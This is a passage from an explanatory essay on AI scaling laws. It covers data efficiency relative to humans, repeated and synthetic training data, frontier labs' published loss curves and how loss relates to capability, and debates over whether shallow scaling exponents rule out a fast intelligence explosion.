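Larger models need less data, and the brain has about 100 trillion synapses, perhaps 20 times as many as the largest models have parameters. Chinchilla's formula limits how much this can help. At the compute-optimal split, the parameter penalty is $\beta/\alpha$ times the data penalty. An infinitely large model would have no parameter penalty, so it could reach the same loss with a data penalty $1+\beta/\alpha$ times as high. The data it needs falls by a factor of

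$$\left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

which is 8.5 with the published exponents and 7.1 with the refitted ones. Patel gives a factor of about ten and concludes that people must be on a different curve.

That follows for models trained in the usual way, with one pass through the text, but size might help more under other kinds of training. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* conjectures that brains combine an enormous number of parameters with very large learning steps and a small, varied, carefully filtered set of experiences.

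### Coefficient, exponent or starting knowledge?

Suppose a person reaches some level of skill after 200 million words and a model reaches it after 10 trillion tokens, 50,000 times as many. The person might have a lower data coefficient or a higher data exponent, or might be born with knowledge equivalent to trillions of tokens. Each possibility implies a different ratio of tokens to words for people with less or more experience. The table uses 0.28 as the model's data exponent and counts each word as one token.

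| Human advantage | Ratio after 20 million words | Ratio after 200 million | Ratio after 2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient 21 times lower | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Exponent of 0.85, with the curves crossing at a million words | 450 | 50,000 | 5.5 million |
| Starting knowledge worth 10 trillion tokens | 500,000 | 50,000 | 5,000 |

To choose between the rows, researchers would have to give people and models the same tests at several levels of experience. The published comparisons mostly give one ratio at one age, for skills that nobody has converted into a loss. Children's brains also grow and change as they take in more words, so even good measurements wouldn't show the effect of data alone.

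Frank notes that children who hear a tenth as much speech can still learn the rules of a new game. This is weak evidence for starting knowledge, or for learning from things other than words. A tenfold cut in data would nearly double the data penalty in the table's top row and multiply it by seven in the middle row, but would hardly change it in the bottom row. However, learning a game is a very coarse test that can't reveal smaller differences.

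### Why do people differ so much?

Human brains vary less than twofold in size, and most people get broadly similar amounts of experience. *Scaling laws vs individual differences* (2022) points out that if ability depended only on size and data, people should be nearly equal. Under Chinchilla's formula, a brain with 10 percent more parameters would reduce the part of the loss that depends on parameter count by only 3 percent. Yet some people make scientific discoveries while others struggle with simple puzzles.

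*Scaling laws vs individual differences* considers several explanations for the differences in ability between people. A tiny improvement in loss might make many more tasks possible, or the differences might be small and only look large to other people. Harmful mutations might make neural signals noisier, so that everyone falls short of what their brain size would allow. Or people's brains might be wired differently enough to follow different scaling curves. The post favours a combination of the first explanation and noise from mutations. Commenters add that genes might alter something like a learning rate, and that a child who loves numbers and thinks about them all day effectively gets different data.

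If noise or badly set learning rates explain much of the difference in ability between people, then even the most able people learn less than a brain of their size could, and human performance isn't a ceiling. This is unproven, because nobody knows how much loss separates an average person from a brilliant one. Still, the differences between people suggest that parameter count and data don't fully determine performance, even among learners with almost the same design.

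### Reading the same text again

Researchers can hold a language model's training text fixed and change only the method. They have a practical reason to do this, because the compute used for pretraining is growing much faster than the supply of web text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites figures of fourfold growth a year for compute and about 3 percent for text.

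The simplest way to get more from a text is to read it again. Muennighoff and colleagues studied this in 2023, and *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarises their result. Up to about four passes, repeated text is almost as good as new text. Useful gains continue to about 16 passes and end at around 40. Muennighoff's team replaced the number of tokens in the scaling law with an effective number,

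$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1-e^{-R/R^{*}}\right),$$

where $U$ is the number of distinct tokens and $R$ the number of passes after the first. With their fitted $R^{*}$ of about 15, four passes are worth 3.7 times the distinct text, 16 passes are worth about 10.6 times, and no number of passes is worth more than about 16 times. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) also draws attention to this ceiling.

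In this formula extra passes never raise the loss, but in practice they do. A model trained too many times on a small text starts to memorise its peculiarities, which is called overfitting, and its loss on new text rises. Kim and colleagues point out that Muennighoff's team left most of the overfitted runs out of the fit. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), the standard model reached its lowest loss on the 16th pass and got steadily worse afterwards. Liu and Gore suggested that more steps on the same text would keep lowering the loss, but this fails for standard training on small texts. It might still hold if something prevents the overfitting.

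### Trading compute for data

Kim and colleagues asked how low the loss could go with 200 million tokens of web text and unlimited compute. They first tuned the standard method, including the number of passes over the data and the model size. Then they raised the weight decay, a setting that pulls the parameters towards zero and so discourages memorisation. The best value for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With this change, larger models were reliably better, even at 140 times Chinchilla's ratio of parameters to tokens.

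They also trained several models on the same text, each with a different random starting point and data order, and averaged their outputs. Averaging across such an ensemble reduces errors because the models' mistakes are partly independent.

| Method, with 200 million tokens | Loss (nats) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training, tuned | 3.75 | measured |
| 300-million-parameter model, heavy weight decay | 3.57 | measured |
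| Heavy weight decay, infinitely large model | 3.43 | extrapolated |
| Ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models | 3.32 | measured |
| Endless ensemble of infinitely large models | 3.17 | extrapolated |

The extrapolated figures are asymptotes, the losses that the fitted curves approach as the models or ensembles grow without limit. Kim and colleagues use them as their main measure because they want to know which method is best when compute is not a constraint. An asymptote for 200 million tokens still includes the extra loss from having so little text, so it isn't the floor of a scaling law.

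By this measure, standard training would need 2.29 times as much text to match heavy weight decay, and 5.17 times as much to match the endless ensemble. The 5.17 figure comes from fitting curves to the asymptotes of other curves, with only a few points in each. An ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each reduced the text needed by a factor of 3.75, which is safer to quote because it involves no extrapolation.

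With heavy weight decay, the parameter exponent was 1.02, three times Chinchilla's. Kim and colleagues suggest that larger models help more when training makes better use of the data. But Bahri and colleagues predict an exponent of 1 for any model with far more parameters than its data can use, so the higher exponent isn't evidence of a better way of learning.

A large ensemble takes a lot of compute to run after training, and distillation reduces that amount. Kim and colleagues used the ensemble of eight to generate text, then trained one 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of this and the original text. It reached a loss of 3.36, keeping 83 percent of the ensemble's advantage. A single model could also teach a new model of the same size to outperform it. That student matched the 3.43 asymptote with no outside data beyond the original 200 million tokens, so the standard method had not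 extracted all the usable information in the text.

This takes a lot of compute. Training five 1.4-billion-parameter models for 16 passes each, which follows the study's rule of thumb for ensembles, uses about $1.3 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP. With enough text, the same compute could train a billion-parameter model on about 21 billion fresh tokens, a hundred times as many as in the ensemble's training set.

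Kim and colleagues report a bigger data saving when they further trained an existing model on mathematical text. Eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6 percent on three mathematics tests, slightly better than one model trained on the full 73 billion. They count this as a 17.5-fold saving, but part of it comes from better settings. Reducing the batch size alone raised the score of a single model trained on 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 34.5 percent, and the 73-billion-token run used the old settings.

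The NanoGPT Slowrun is a contest to learn as much as possible from 100 million tokens, with no limit on compute. In March 2026 its organiser, Q Labs, announced in *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) that ten models with 1.8 billion parameters each had together matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens. A child hears about 100 million tokens by early adolescence. A tenfold saving closes one of the four or five orders of magnitude between the amount of language people learn from and the amount used to train current models.

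Other methods get more from repeated text. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that hiding random parts of the input during training improves scaling. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* found that replacing tokens with random ones works better than hiding them, and combining different kinds of disturbance works better still. In *When Data Is Scarce* (2026), networks with most of their parameters set to zero used repeated data more efficiently than ordinary ones.

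### Making new text from old

A model can train on new versions of a text instead of repeating the original. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite each of 164,000 web documents as an encyclopedia article, up to 32 times. Mixing these versions with the 200 million original tokens lowered the loss on ordinary web text from 3.55 to 3.41 nats, which would otherwise have taken 1.48 times as much real data. Joining all the versions of a document into one long document raised this factor to 1.64. The best method split each document into pieces and inserted explanations of how each piece led to the next, which raised the factor to 1.80.

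The rewriting model was Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Some of its knowledge may have leaked into the new versions, so the experiment can't establish how much 200 million tokens contain. The researchers argue that leakage isn't the whole explanation, partly because more capable students gained more from the synthetic text. Self-distillation is cleaner evidence because it involves no outside model.

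*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes SynPro, a generator that shifts towards material the model being trained hasn't yet learned. SynPro got up to 5.2 times as many effective tokens from a fixed text as repeating that text did.

Synthetic data can also supply starting knowledge through pre-pretraining, in which a model trains on artificial, non-language sequences before any text. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) found that this saved a 3-billion-parameter model at least 21 billion tokens of text. Earlier work had attributed such savings to a head start in grammar, but the paper found no consistent evidence of one. Pre-pretraining is a rough analogue of what evolution might provide to humans, but it saves billions of tokens, and closing the gap with human learning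 would require saving trillions.

### Do the savings last at larger scale?

Most of these experiments used less than a ten-thousandth of the text in a large training run, so it matters whether the savings changed as the experiments grew.

| Method | Range tested | Change in the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy weight decay | 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens | stayed near 2 times |
| Ensembles with heavy weight decay | 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens | stayed at about 5 times |
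| Joined or expanded synthetic documents | 4 to 32 versions per document | advantage over simple rewriting grew from 0.02 to 0.07 nats |
| SynPro | 400 million to 2 billion parameters | went from nearly as good as fresh text to better |
| Pre-pretraining | 500 million to 7 billion parameters, up to 100 billion tokens | persisted |

The growth in the synthetic-document row came from adding generated text while the amount of real text stayed fixed. It shows that extra compute kept helping, but not that the scaling curve for real data is steeper.

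The 2025 study by Kim and colleagues is the most useful one on exponents. They fitted loss against the amount of real text separately for standard training, heavy weight decay and ensembles. All three data exponents were between 0.23 and 0.24, and the loss floors were similar. The fivefold reduction in data therefore seems to reflect a coefficient lower by a factor of about 1.5, and would be the same at any scale.

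Each fit used only four amounts of text, covering a factor of eight. Even the difference between 0.23 and 0.24 would change the saving by about half over a further 10,000-fold increase in text, and the true uncertainty is probably larger. Testing the prediction directly would take a very large amount of compute, because compute grows with the square of the amount of text if the number of parameters per token stays the same. At 15 trillion tokens, the ensemble of five would need about 100 trillion parameters per model and $7.5 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP.

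## What does a lower loss say about ability?

Kim and colleagues measured most of their data savings by loss. Loss matters mainly as an indicator of what a model can do, but ability on a particular task can change much faster than loss does.

### Small changes in an average

A model can gain a new ability with hardly any visible change in its loss curve, because the loss is an average over all tokens and predicting most of them takes no special skill. Suppose one token in a thousand is the result of a calculation, and a model learns to do such calculations. If the probability it gives to the right result rises from 1 percent to 90 percent, the loss on those tokens falls by 4.5 nats, but the average loss falls by only 0.0045. On Chinchilla's published curve at $10^{25}$ FLOP, using 21 percent more compute would lower the loss by the same amount.

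Long tasks add a second effect. Suppose a task has many steps and fails if any step fails, and the chance of failing at each step falls as $C^{-1/6}$, the rate Liu and Gore predict for the reducible loss. Each row of this made-up example has half the per-step failure rate of the row above.

| Relative compute | Failure rate per step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 100 steps | Success on 1,000 steps | Steps completed half the time |
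|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 82% | 13% | 0.0000002% | 34 |
| 64 | 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 4,096 | 0.5% | 95% | 61% | 0.7% | 138 |
| 262,144 | 0.25% | 98% | 78% | 8% | 277 |

Scores on a benchmark of 100-step tasks would rise steeply, while scores on one of 1,000-step tasks would barely rise until the last row. The failure rate follows the same power law throughout. The length of task the model can complete also keeps doubling, even as the loss approaches a floor.

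Each doubling of task length still takes 64 times the compute. The arithmetic explains why a model's abilities can change a lot while its loss curve looks flat, but it assumes that the model never recovers from a mistake. A model that learned to catch and repair half of its mistakes could do tasks about twice as long at the same loss.

### OpenAI's loss history

In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of its base models since GPT-3.5, in a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A base model has had only pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. OpenAI measured every model on the same held-out code from its own codebase.

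| Log-perplexity | Model | Abilities that Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 | GPT-4 | useful step-by-step reasoning in writing |
| about 0.76 | a model from 2026 | solving open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | none yet | further large advances, of unknown kind |

If these figures are in nats, the typical (geometric mean) probability the model gave to the correct token was 37 percent for GPT-3.5, 40 percent for GPT-4 and 47 percent for the model that began solving open problems. Those percentages give little indication of how much the models differ in mathematical ability. Pachocki writes that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at these losses, and he doesn't know which abilities will appear in the next range. He still proposes that developers use loss, among other measurements, to agree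 on limits to development.

The link between 0.76 and mathematics is only a correlation. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, accepts Pachocki's account of the sudden results but points out that everything about the models was improving over the same period. The lower loss may have been one of several causes.

The curve also has an odd bend in February 2026, after which the loss fell about seven times as fast. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data for METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the bend and by about 0.156 a year after it. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that other ways of fitting the trend give a factor of between four and ten.

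### Is the bend in the curve real?

Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it is possible, and notes that OpenAI acknowledges having little held-out data.

A change of tokeniser is one possible source of error. GPT-4o introduced a tokeniser with a vocabulary about twice as large as the one GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used. Its tokens are longer, so the same text has fewer of them and each carries more of the total loss. If the new tokeniser produced 10 percent fewer tokens, a model as good as GPT-4 would score 1.01 instead of 0.91. Without a correction, the switch would hide real progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and make the trend before 2026 look too flat. It wouldn't explain the steep fall in 2026, which came long after the switch.

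The choice of test text matters too. Pachocki acknowledges that predicting code is a poor measure of the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what they were trained on. If OpenAI has been training its newest models on more code that resembles its own, loss on this test would fall faster than loss on other text.

Jared Kaplan replied to Pachocki on December 4, 2026, by publishing Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. Anthropic uses different test data and units from OpenAI, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. METR thinks that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's, and that part of the contrast comes from OpenAI's flat stretch before 2026.

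机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) lists individual figures that suggest a modest change. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.250 in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. The best model Anthropic has released since then, Claude Fable 5.2, has a loss of 0.237. An unreleased model reached 0.225 in November, which makes the later rate about 0.043 a year. Comparing the two rates is a little unfair because the chart marks no unreleased models from earlier years. Anthropic's curve is therefore weak evidence of a bend, and no evidence of one as sharp as OpenAI's.

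Companies' losses would be easier to compare if they were reported in bits per byte, which is the total loss divided by the length of the text in bytes, so it doesn't depend on the tokeniser. Microsoft could compare its MAI-2 base model directly with the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because it uses OpenAI's tokeniser and had access to the same test set. Microsoft's model scored 0.819, close to OpenAI's score.

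### The same drop with different floors

Pachocki also says that OpenAI doesn't know the entropy of its test data, so the floor of the curve is unknown. That makes it very hard to say how much progress a given drop in loss represents. Suppose the reducible loss falls as $C^{-1/6}$. Going from a loss of $L_1$ to $L_2$ then takes

$$\left(\frac{L_1-E}{L_2-E}\right)^{6}$$

times the compute, where $E$ is the floor. The table applies this to the step from GPT-4 to the model at 0.76, to OpenAI's best unreleased model in November 2026, at 0.732, and to the top of Pachocki's next range.

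| Assumed floor | From 0.91 to 0.76 | From 0.76 to 0.732 | From 0.76 to 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 times | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 0.5 | 15 times | 2 times | 4.8 times |
| 0.6 | 53 times | 3.2 times | 17 times |
| 0.7 | 1,800 times | 43 times | impossible |

This is an illustration rather than an estimate, because nobody outside OpenAI knows the exponent for its models on this code either. The factors are for effective compute, so better methods could supply much or all of the increase without a larger training run. The factors depend far more on the floor than on the exponent. The Chinchilla fits give exponents from 0.154 to 0.178. Using 0.154 changes the factor of 15 to 19 and the factor of 1,800 to 3,400, while using 0.178 changes them to 13 and 1,100.

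The published losses show only that the floor is below about 0.73. Fits to other code don't narrow it down, since *Scaling Laws for Code* found a substantial floor with one formula and almost none with another. Pachocki expects the loss to fall more slowly as it nears the floor, but each small drop to bring a larger leap in intelligence. The table shows the slowing, with a drop of 0.028 corresponding to anything from 1.3 to 43 times the compute. The larger leaps also require ability to keep improving with effective compute, which the loss curve can't show.

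### Equal losses and unequal abilities

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he objects to treating loss as a measure of ability, and compares it with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on this scale, and GPT-5 scores 150 on the public index.

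| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic's models, on its own test data** | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Unreleased, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
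| Unreleased, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |
| **OpenAI's models, on its own code** | | |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

The three Sonnets have almost the same loss, but their scores span more than 10 points. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Anthropic tested Claude models with their best internal settings and OpenAI's models with public ones, which would favour Claude in a comparison between the two companies. The difference in settings can't explain gaps between models from the same company.

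Independent scores also place o3 above GPT-4.5. In the data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, o3 scores 146.8 and GPT-4.5 scores 137.2, and their uncertainty ranges don't overlap. The same data put GPT-4 at 125.8 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, at 152.0. Yet Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

Loss is still evidence of ability. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are a fairer comparison than GPT-4.5 and o3 because both answer without reasoning at length first, and the one with the lower loss scores 10 points higher. Across Anthropic's three unreleased models, loss falls by 0.013 and the score rises by 10.5 points, though their later training may also have improved from one to the next. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's summary that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities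 but not an upper bound."

Even the lower bound depends on how a developer trains the model. According to 机器之心, Kaplan lists several choices that can raise the measured loss without weakening the finished model, such as a different learning-rate decay at the end of pretraining, an additional training objective, or test data formatted differently from the training data.

A single capability score also omits differences between domains. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167. OpenAI measures loss on code, but the model's lead is in mathematics.

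### What reinforcement learning and reasoning add

Models with equal loss differ in ability mainly because of two things that the loss doesn't reflect. One is reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. RL begins after pretraining, so it can't change a loss measured on the base model.

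The other is reasoning at run time. A model may nearly always fail to multiply two long numbers if it has to answer immediately, but it may succeed if it can first write out the partial products. Writing gives it more computation for each answer and a chance to check its work. The model can't do this when its loss is measured, because it has to predict each token of an existing text immediately. RL makes run-time reasoning more effective by teaching a model to make good use of a long written argument.

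Three METR researchers have used this to explain why OpenAI's loss curve bends in 2026 but the capability indices don't. They suggest, Techkoll reports, that models differ both in the quality of the base model and in how effectively they use additional output tokens. Scores on benchmarks that don't limit output length depend on both. If OpenAI improved mainly the use of output tokens in some years and mainly the base model in others, the scores could rise steadily while the loss stayed flat and then dropped. METR presents this as a hypothesis in a lightly reviewed research note. It is consistent with an OpenAI finding, mentioned by 机器之心, that models with lower loss can do more tasks without written reasoning.

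The timing of progress on the index also suggests that RL contributed. Epoch AI found that the best score began to rise 90 percent faster around April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and the leading developers turned to RL. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist looks at each company separately and finds that OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's in late 2025. Because each company had only one such speedup, nostalgebraist suspects that both were caused by large-scale RL for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later. Others attribute the second speedup to help from coding agents.

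### How RL and run-time compute scale

Neither reinforcement learning nor reasoning at run time has a scaling law as well tested as the ones for pretraining. When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it published plots showing that accuracy on a mathematics competition rose roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the compute used for each. Accuracy can't exceed 100 percent, so these lines have to flatten eventually.

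Khatri, Madaan and colleagues fitted S-shaped curves to RL runs in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), a study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Some changes to the training recipe raised the level at which performance flattened out, but many others only changed how much compute it took to reach that level. This is similar to the difference between a lower floor and a lower coefficient in pretraining. In both cases, a recipe that looks better in a short run may flatten out at a worse level.

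For run-time compute, the simplest case is to let a model try a problem several times and count it as solved if any attempt works. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, studied this on programming problems. They found that the negative logarithm of the success rate, $-\ln Q$, falls as a power of the number of attempts $k$, and fitted

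$$\ln(-\ln Q) = \ln A + \alpha\ln C + \beta\ln k + \delta\,\ln C\,\ln k,$$

where $C$ is training compute. The last term allows the two kinds of compute to interact. In their data, the line against $k$ was steeper for models with more training compute, so extra attempts helped the better-trained models more. The formula predicted the success rates of held-out runs, with more compute or more attempts than the fitted ones, to within about 3 percentage points on average.

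The chance that every attempt fails can follow a power law in the number of attempts when averaged over a benchmark, even though it falls exponentially on any one problem. If each attempt at a problem succeeds half the time, the chance of ten failures in a row is about one in a thousand. The average falls more slowly because the problems differ widely in difficulty. If the chance of success per attempt is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across problems, the average chance that all $k$ attempts fail is exactly $1/(k+1)$. The hardest problems slow the fall of this average, much as rare facts slow the fall of a model's loss.

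Repeated attempts are useful only if there is a way to identify a correct one. Tests can check a program and a proof checker can check a formal proof, but an essay has neither. The formula for independent attempts also shouldn't be applied to long reasoning, because there the model builds on its earlier steps.

### Predicting benchmark scores

Developers would like to predict abilities as reliably as they predict loss. A natural method is to predict the loss from compute, then the benchmark score from the loss. This works better for some tests than for others. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced part of the difficulty to how multiple-choice tests are scored.

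One study examined five families of models on twelve benchmarks, one question at a time. Scoring starts from the log-probability that the model gives to the correct answer, among everything it could write. The scorer then rescales the probabilities of the listed options to add up to 1, and marks the model right if the correct option has the largest share. On a set of school science questions, the log-probability had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90 percent of the questions. After the rescaling, that was true of only about 40 percent, and marking answers right or wrong weakened the relationship further.

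Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is hard to predict from loss because it also depends on the probabilities a model gives the wrong answers. Suppose that as a model grows, the probability of the correct answer rises from 1 percent to 3 percent, and that of the leading wrong answer rises from 0.5 percent to 4 percent. The larger model has a lower loss on the correct answer but gets the question wrong. Predicting accuracy therefore requires predicting how the probabilities of the wrong answers change, which the loss on ordinary text doesn't measure. Schaeffer and colleagues also tried a smoother score that gives partial credit, but it didn't restore predictability.

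Averages over many questions behave better than single questions. Krajewski and colleagues trained models of up to 17 billion parameters in 130 experiments and skipped the loss altogether. For a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, they fitted

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}},$$

where $Q$ is accuracy after subtracting the score from guessing. The result is an S-shaped curve in $\ln C$. It has the same form as the success rate on the many-step tasks above, where $-\ln Q$ is close to the number of steps times the failure rate, although the fit doesn't prove that benchmark questions work that way.

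This formula used runs of up to $6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP to predict accuracy on twelve benchmarks, with an average error of 2.0 percentage points. The largest error was 5.6 points, on school mathematics problems. A more flexible broken power law had an average error of 2.5 points. Predicting directly from compute also beat the two-stage method, which accumulates errors from both stages.

The test runs used at most 6.7 times as much compute as the largest run in the fit, and all the models followed one recipe. Compute predicts ability poorly across different recipes. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, as reported in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, but GPT-5 scores about 13 points higher on the public index. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than $10^{26}$ FLOP. Kaplan considers total training compute much less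 informative about ability than loss is, because methods have improved so quickly.

Krajewski and colleagues also left out runs that scored less than 5 points above guessing, because those results were too noisy. Earlier work by Du and colleagues, which Schaeffer and colleagues cite, likewise found that abilities become predictable only after the loss has fallen below some threshold. Both methods can extend a curve that has started to rise, but neither can predict when a flat curve will start rising. For an ability that every smaller model lacks, such as solving open problems in mathematics, the small runs provide no data points to fit.

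## Do the exponents show a limit on intelligence itself?

Runs on small models can't show when a new ability will appear, but some writers draw a much broader conclusion from the scaling curves. They argue that the shallow slopes reveal a limit on intelligence itself, which no better method could escape. The full argument has four premises:

1. Loss falls as a power law on many tasks and in many kinds of network.
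2. The slopes are shallow, and decades of research have hardly changed them.
3. A pattern that survives so many changes of method probably belongs to learning itself.
4. When loss falls slowly, intelligence rises slowly.

If all four are true, each gain in intelligence takes many times the resources of the one before, whatever the method. An AI that redesigned itself would also need these growing resources, so it couldn't get much smarter quickly.

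### Versions of the argument

In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, Toby Ord argues that returns to scaling are poor. He defines accuracy as one divided by the loss. Kaplan's compute exponent of 0.050 then means that compute has to grow as the 20th power of accuracy, and computer scientists would rarely call a problem tractable if the compute it required grew that fast. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord called this "a pretty bad scaling relationship."

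But Ord suggests that other approaches to intelligence might scale much better, and he takes the human mind as evidence that this is possible. He does doubt that self-improving AI will cause an intelligence explosion. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), his main reason is that research also requires choosing experiments and inventing concepts, which AI systems had not yet shown they could do. He adds that even if AI could do all of the research, rising complexity or fundamental limits might make progress level off.

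A 2026 essay, *Intelligence Scales as the Logarithm of Compute and Data*, comes closer to the full argument. Its author says that AI's success rate on a typical benchmark rises from 10 to 90 percent as effective compute grows about tenfold, and that a person's chance of answering a given intelligence-test question correctly rises by the same amount over about 50 IQ points. The essay equates the two, so a tenfold increase in effective compute is worth roughly 50 points, though it allows anything from 25 to 100. At 50 points each, going from IQ 100 to IQ 1,000 would take 18 tenfold increases. The author expects about five from better chips and perhaps five from better algorithms, and concludes that it is "really hard work to generate an intelligence explosion."

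*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* argues that extra compute is useful only with extra data, and that developers already train on much of the best text. Beyond that text, new knowledge has to come from experiments, which are slow. The author also expects improvements in algorithms to run out, as they largely did for sorting. *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall* argues that an AI that beats human experts but costs $1 billion to run for a day's tasks couldn't start an intelligence explosion.

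Some arguments for a limit don't depend on scaling laws. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers argues from the physical reality of computation, and physical limits on chips would apply whatever the exponents were.

### The case for another curve

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes rejects the inference from today's slopes to a limit on intelligence itself. He expects a new kind of AI that learns more like the brain does, and says "the compute-versus-performance curves that we're used to today are just irrelevant" to it. As evidence, he points out that LSTMs and transformers already follow different curves. He also argues that the human brain must use a fairly simple learning algorithm, because its design fits in a small genome, yet people with that same design invented farming, science and computers.

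Byrnes guesses that a human-level AI of this kind could learn from scratch on something like one gaming graphics card. He bases this guess on his views about which computations the brain performs. It doesn't follow from the existence of different curves, and no experiment has come close to confirming it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, expects AI progress to come in sudden jumps. Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, expects it to be smoother. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy compares their positions in *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* and finds fast progress fairly plausible. She thinks current AI lacks several algorithmic properties that people have, and that adding them will probably take qualitative advances.

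A commenter on Kosoy's review expects gradual progress until AI can do research by itself, because different architectures seem to share similar scaling laws. After that, the commenter thinks a jump to superintelligence within months is feasible, since AIs would do research much faster than people.

### Does a common pattern have to be universal?

Nearly all the networks behind the third premise are trained with gradients, and the language models also predict human text through a softmax and learn from examples they didn't choose. Any of these features could produce the shared pattern. A survey of such networks, however many architectures it includes, can't show whether the pattern comes from learning in general or only from this family of methods.

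Some methods outside the family also don't follow the pattern. On random walks, simple counting has a better data exponent than a transformer, and networks with built-in symmetry learn molecular forces with a much steeper slope. These examples refute the general claim that a slope common among neural networks is a limit on every learner, though they don't show that a better method exists for language.

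Even if every learner had to follow a power law, the exponent wouldn't have to be small. At a compute exponent of 0.5, halving the reducible loss would take four times the compute instead of about 100 times. The argument for a limit depends on the small exponent being universal, and the shared shape of the curves is not evidence that it is.

Nobody has a proof that rules out much better methods of learning from text with a fixed compute budget. The sorting example in *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* shows why such a proof matters. BubbleSort, from 1956, makes about $n^2$ comparisons to sort $n$ items, apart from a constant factor. Without a proof, a researcher in 1958 could have mistaken that growth rate for a property of sorting itself. QuickSort, from 1959, makes about $n\log n$ comparisons on average, which for a million items is more than 10,000 times fewer. Later gains were small because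 a short proof rules out a much better method based on comparisons.

Learning from a fixed supply of text may have a tighter limit if new text keeps revealing independent facts. But that limit would apply only to learning from that text. A system that ran experiments, practised against itself or asked its own questions would get different data, and its learning curve could have a different slope. The comment on Kosoy's review calls this self-generated data a wildcard that might disrupt gradual progress.

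Supporters of a limit can fairly reply that new data can be hard to get. Models can practise millions of times where a computer can check the result, but most work offers no such check. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord gives the example of an AI that would have to run 100,000 unprofitable cafes before it learned by trial and error to run a profitable one. Better simulations or better use of each attempt could reduce that number. Still, some experiments take months however clever the experimenter is, which could slow progress in medicine or engineering even if the scaling curves were much steeper.

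### Does a shallow slope mean slow gains in intelligence?

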